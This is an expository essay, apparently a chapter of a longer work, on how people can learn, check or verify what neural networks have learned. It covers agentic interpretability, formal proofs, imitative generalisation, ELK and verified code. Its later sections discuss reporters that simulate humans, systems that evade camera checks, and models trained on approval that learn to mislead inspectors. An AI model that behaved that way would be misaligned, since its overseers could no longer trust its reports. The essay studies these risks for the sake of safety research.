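A person who can't understand a law from its formula may still learn it from a good teacher. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people the concepts the models have learned, through conversation. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for questions. This position paper from Google DeepMind reports no experiments.

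An AI tutor could, for example, teach the forces in the Emory plasma, which depend on five numbers. It could start with two identical spheres at the same height and ask the learner how each would move, then raise one slightly and ask again. If the learner still expected equal and opposite forces, that answer would show what the tutor needed to explain, which is harder to find out from a textbook exercise.

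Kim and colleagues want the tutor to choose problems that learners can solve only with some guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could discuss its moves, set puzzles that target a player's weaknesses and answer questions. The grandmasters in the chess study had none of this help. Like Schut's group, Kim and colleagues think machine concepts may need new names.

Let x be an input to the model, y its output, and c = f(x, y) the concept, such as whether the model predicts an attraction. To test the learner after the conversation, the experimenter asks for estimates of c on new examples and counts how often they match f(x, y). If nobody can calculate c, the experimenter can test whether the learner does better at some task, such as winning chess games.

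Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. No two conversations are the same, so experiments are hard to repeat. A conversation may also leave out important parts of a model's behavior. And models often can't explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can't always explain the grammar they use. A separate AI tutor wouldn't need the physics network to explain itself, but it would have to study the network with probes, interventions and searches for formulas, as human researchers do.

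*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a different approach, in which AI agents develop models that other AI agents can read easily. In its tests, language models read the developed models, and the ones they understood best also tended to be more useful to agents in later tasks. It is unclear whether people would find the same models easy to read. If only AI systems can understand them, people will need either an explanation they can trust or a way to check the results without one.

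### Checking without understanding

We can test a law by experiment even if nobody understands it. If a law passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of similar cases, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This applies only to cases like those tested, so 300 tests on slow spheres don't show whether the law holds for fast ones. Simulations are cheaper than experiments, but they can only check a law against the physics already in the simulator.

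People can sometimes check one simple property of a complicated function. A Lyapunov function, for example, is never negative and never increases as a system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding a suitable one shows that the system is stable. Lyapunov functions are very hard to find, but the size of any decaying mode in the Duke models is a candidate. The one for the nerve cell has an intricate shape and no known formula, but Moore and colleagues calculated its value along recorded trajectories and confirmed that it fell. This is good evidence of stability for those trajectories, but it doesn't prove that others behave the same way.

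A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. Consider a tiny network with one input:

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x)

Suppose engineers need y to stay at or below 2 whenever x is between 0 and 3. Each of the two terms is at most 2 over that range, so y is at most 4, which is true but not good enough. Now split the range into three:

- From 0 to 1, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 2.
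- From 1 to 2, each term is at most 1.
- From 2 to 3, the first term is at most 2 and the second is 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and we have proved it without testing individual values or knowing what y represents. A computer can do the same for larger networks, but the work grows quickly. Splitting the range of each of 20 inputs into three parts would produce about 3.5 billion cases.

The proof also applies only to the network. If y is the predicted load on a bridge, the engineers have proved that the prediction stays below the limit, but the real load may still exceed it.

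Checking the law is the only response that works for all four obstacles, including the lack of a short description, but it doesn't give people an explanation.

### Networks as microscopes

AI safety researchers face a harder version of this problem. They want to know what a powerful AI system has learned before people rely on it, but the system may have learned things that no person knows.

Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, suggested using networks as microscopes. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but cautioned that this was his interpretation of Olah's views. Developers would train a network to predict data but would not let it act. People would study what it had learned and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. With Google Translate, for example, people would extract the knowledge of language that its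 translations depend on, instead of just using the translations. Extracting a force law from a graph network is a small example of this.

The idea depends on people being able to read large networks. Olah thought that with enough effort people could turn a network into faithful, understandable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. Nobody holds all of the kernel's tens of millions of lines in mind, but programmers can understand it by studying one part at a time. People could understand a network's code the same way only if the network also divides into parts.

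Olah also expected the difficulty of understanding a model to vary with the model's ability. He expected very simple models to be easy to understand, and somewhat better ones to use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Stronger models would then become clearer until they passed human level, when their concepts would become precise but alien. His evidence for the middle stages was that InceptionV1, a newer image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, but this comparison is little evidence for a claim about systems beyond human level.

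Later results in physics are mixed. Richardson's group learned a rule about nuclei from a small network. In Walrus, a much larger network, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald couldn't find features that kept the same meaning across different flows.

The main objection is economic, because a company that has to study a network before acting will be slower than one that lets an AI agent act directly. According to Hubinger, Olah mostly agreed that microscopes would be uncompetitive, though he thought a group with a large lead might be able to rely on them for some time.

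### Searching for explanations that people find plausible

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Beth Barnes, 2021) explains Paul Christiano's proposal to search directly for a readable explanation. Symbolic regression does something similar when it searches data for a formula without first training a network.

Suppose a network is trained to identify dog breeds from labelled photographs, and every husky in them is standing on snow. The network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf, or that any picture with white pixels at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs perfectly, but the second will fail on a husky standing on grass.

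The method looks for written instructions z with the highest score:

score = log(plausibility of z) + Σ log(probability of each label, given the photograph and z)

People judge plausibility and probability, and AI models learn to imitate those judgments so that the search can consider many more instructions. Suppose both rules fit the labels equally well, and the second part of each score totals −20. If people give the fluffy-dog rule a plausibility of one in ten and the white-pixel rule one in 10,000, the scores are −22.3 and −29.2. The fluffy-dog rule has the higher score, so people use it to label the new photographs.

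Barnes calls this a research proposal rather than an algorithm because serious problems remain open. Long texts are hard to search through, and words may be a poor way to express what a network has learned about images or proteins. She therefore also considers using a network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person could then recognise a husky by reading the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat, without calculating anything from the pixels.

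Relying on human judgment creates another problem in physics. Astronomers before Kepler found circles far more plausible than ellipses, and with few observations, their preference would have decided the score. Accurate observations can overcome such a preference, because the second part of the score grows with the amount of data, but nobody knows in advance how much data will be enough.

### Asking a network what it knows

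The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* addresses a related problem. It uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A thief might make the camera images look normal after taking the diamond, so people want the reporter to answer from what the system has inferred about the diamond itself.

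During training, people can correct the reporter only in cases they understand. Two very different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases. One translates the system's knowledge directly. The other, which ARC calls a human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the pictures and gives that answer.

Suppose, in a similar case from astronomy, that a network in 1840 had inferred an unseen planet from the irregular motion of Uranus, and that its reporter had been trained on questions about systems in which every planet was visible. A direct translator and a human simulator would both have answered every training question correctly. When asked what was pulling on Uranus, the direct translator would have reported an unknown body, while the human simulator would have listed only the planets that astronomers knew.

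ARC describes the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a person's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* also says that training can produce kinds of understanding that a process of inquiry people can follow can't match with similar computing power. Extra cameras might help people check on the diamond, but ARC doesn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way around any number of them. Physics differs in this respect. Nothing was trying to mislead the astronomers who looked for Neptune, and they could use better telescopes.

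ARC later offered prizes for solutions. One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The pictures are identical, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different ones. The strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. It received an honourable mention, but a reporter could give different answers without being truthful.

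### Turning learned skills into verified code

In 2023, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed using neural networks only for learning. Other AI tools would then convert what a network had learned into ordinary code, which would be used in the network's place, and produce a formal proof that the code meets requirements set by people. Finding such a proof may take great intelligence, but a short, simple program can check it. People could therefore use code they didn't understand, even if it came from an AI system they didn't trust.

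In 2024, Tegmark's group reported an early test with networks trained on 62 small computing tasks. Its program turned the networks for 32 of the tasks into working Python code. These tasks, such as simple arithmetic on lists of digits, can be done by short programs. If a network has learned something with no short description, the code may be as long as the network, and the proof far longer.

Another problem is stating the requirements precisely, which is easy for "the program must sort a list" but much harder for "the system must not harm anyone." A proof about the physical world also depends on a model of that world. Someone could prove that a controller keeps a satellite in orbit under Newton's law, but the proof would not cover a force that the model left out.

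### When a satisfying explanation is wrong

All of these responses except checking can produce an explanation that people like but that is false. In Barnes's example, someone labels a network's snow detector a "husky detector". The label works perfectly on photographs where every husky stands on snow. It is also short and easy to understand, and it will make people more confident in a network that is making a mistake.

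Researchers can check an explanation by testing whether people can use it to predict both what the network will do and what will happen in the world. This is a better check than asking people whether they find the explanation convincing, which can't reveal the problem.

| Predicts the network? | Predicts the world? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation is good, at least in the cases tested |
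| Yes | No | The explanation is faithful, but the network is wrong |
| No | Yes | The explanation describes a real law that the network doesn't follow exactly |
| No | No | The explanation is misleading |

Experimenters should choose test cases in which the explanation and its best rival disagree, such as a husky on grass or a greyhound on snow. If only 1% of the photographs show a husky without snow or snow without a husky, someone who trusts the false label will still predict both the detector's output and the true breed correctly in 99% of them. For the pendulum, experimenters should ask about a swing of 90 degrees.

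Giving some people a false explanation that sounds equally good would also help. If both groups feel equally confident, their confidence is not evidence of understanding. If both groups also predict equally well, the test has found no benefit from the real explanation.

Developers who train an AI system to explain things must keep some of these test cases out of training. If they reward the system for explanations people approve of, it may learn to win approval whether or not its explanations are accurate. Olah and his co-authors, whom Hubinger quotes, saw a similar risk: training a network to look right in an interpretability tool might teach it to mislead the people inspecting it. Rewarding the system when the learner makes accurate predictions is safer, but the system could still teach tricks that work only on familiar questions.

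Checking an explanation against the world requires answers that don't come from the explainer. Physicists can usually get them by measuring something. But they can't yet measure the climate of 2100, so they can only test what the explanation of a forecast for that year implies about the next few years or about past climates. An explanation could pass those tests and still be wrong about conditions the Earth has never experienced.
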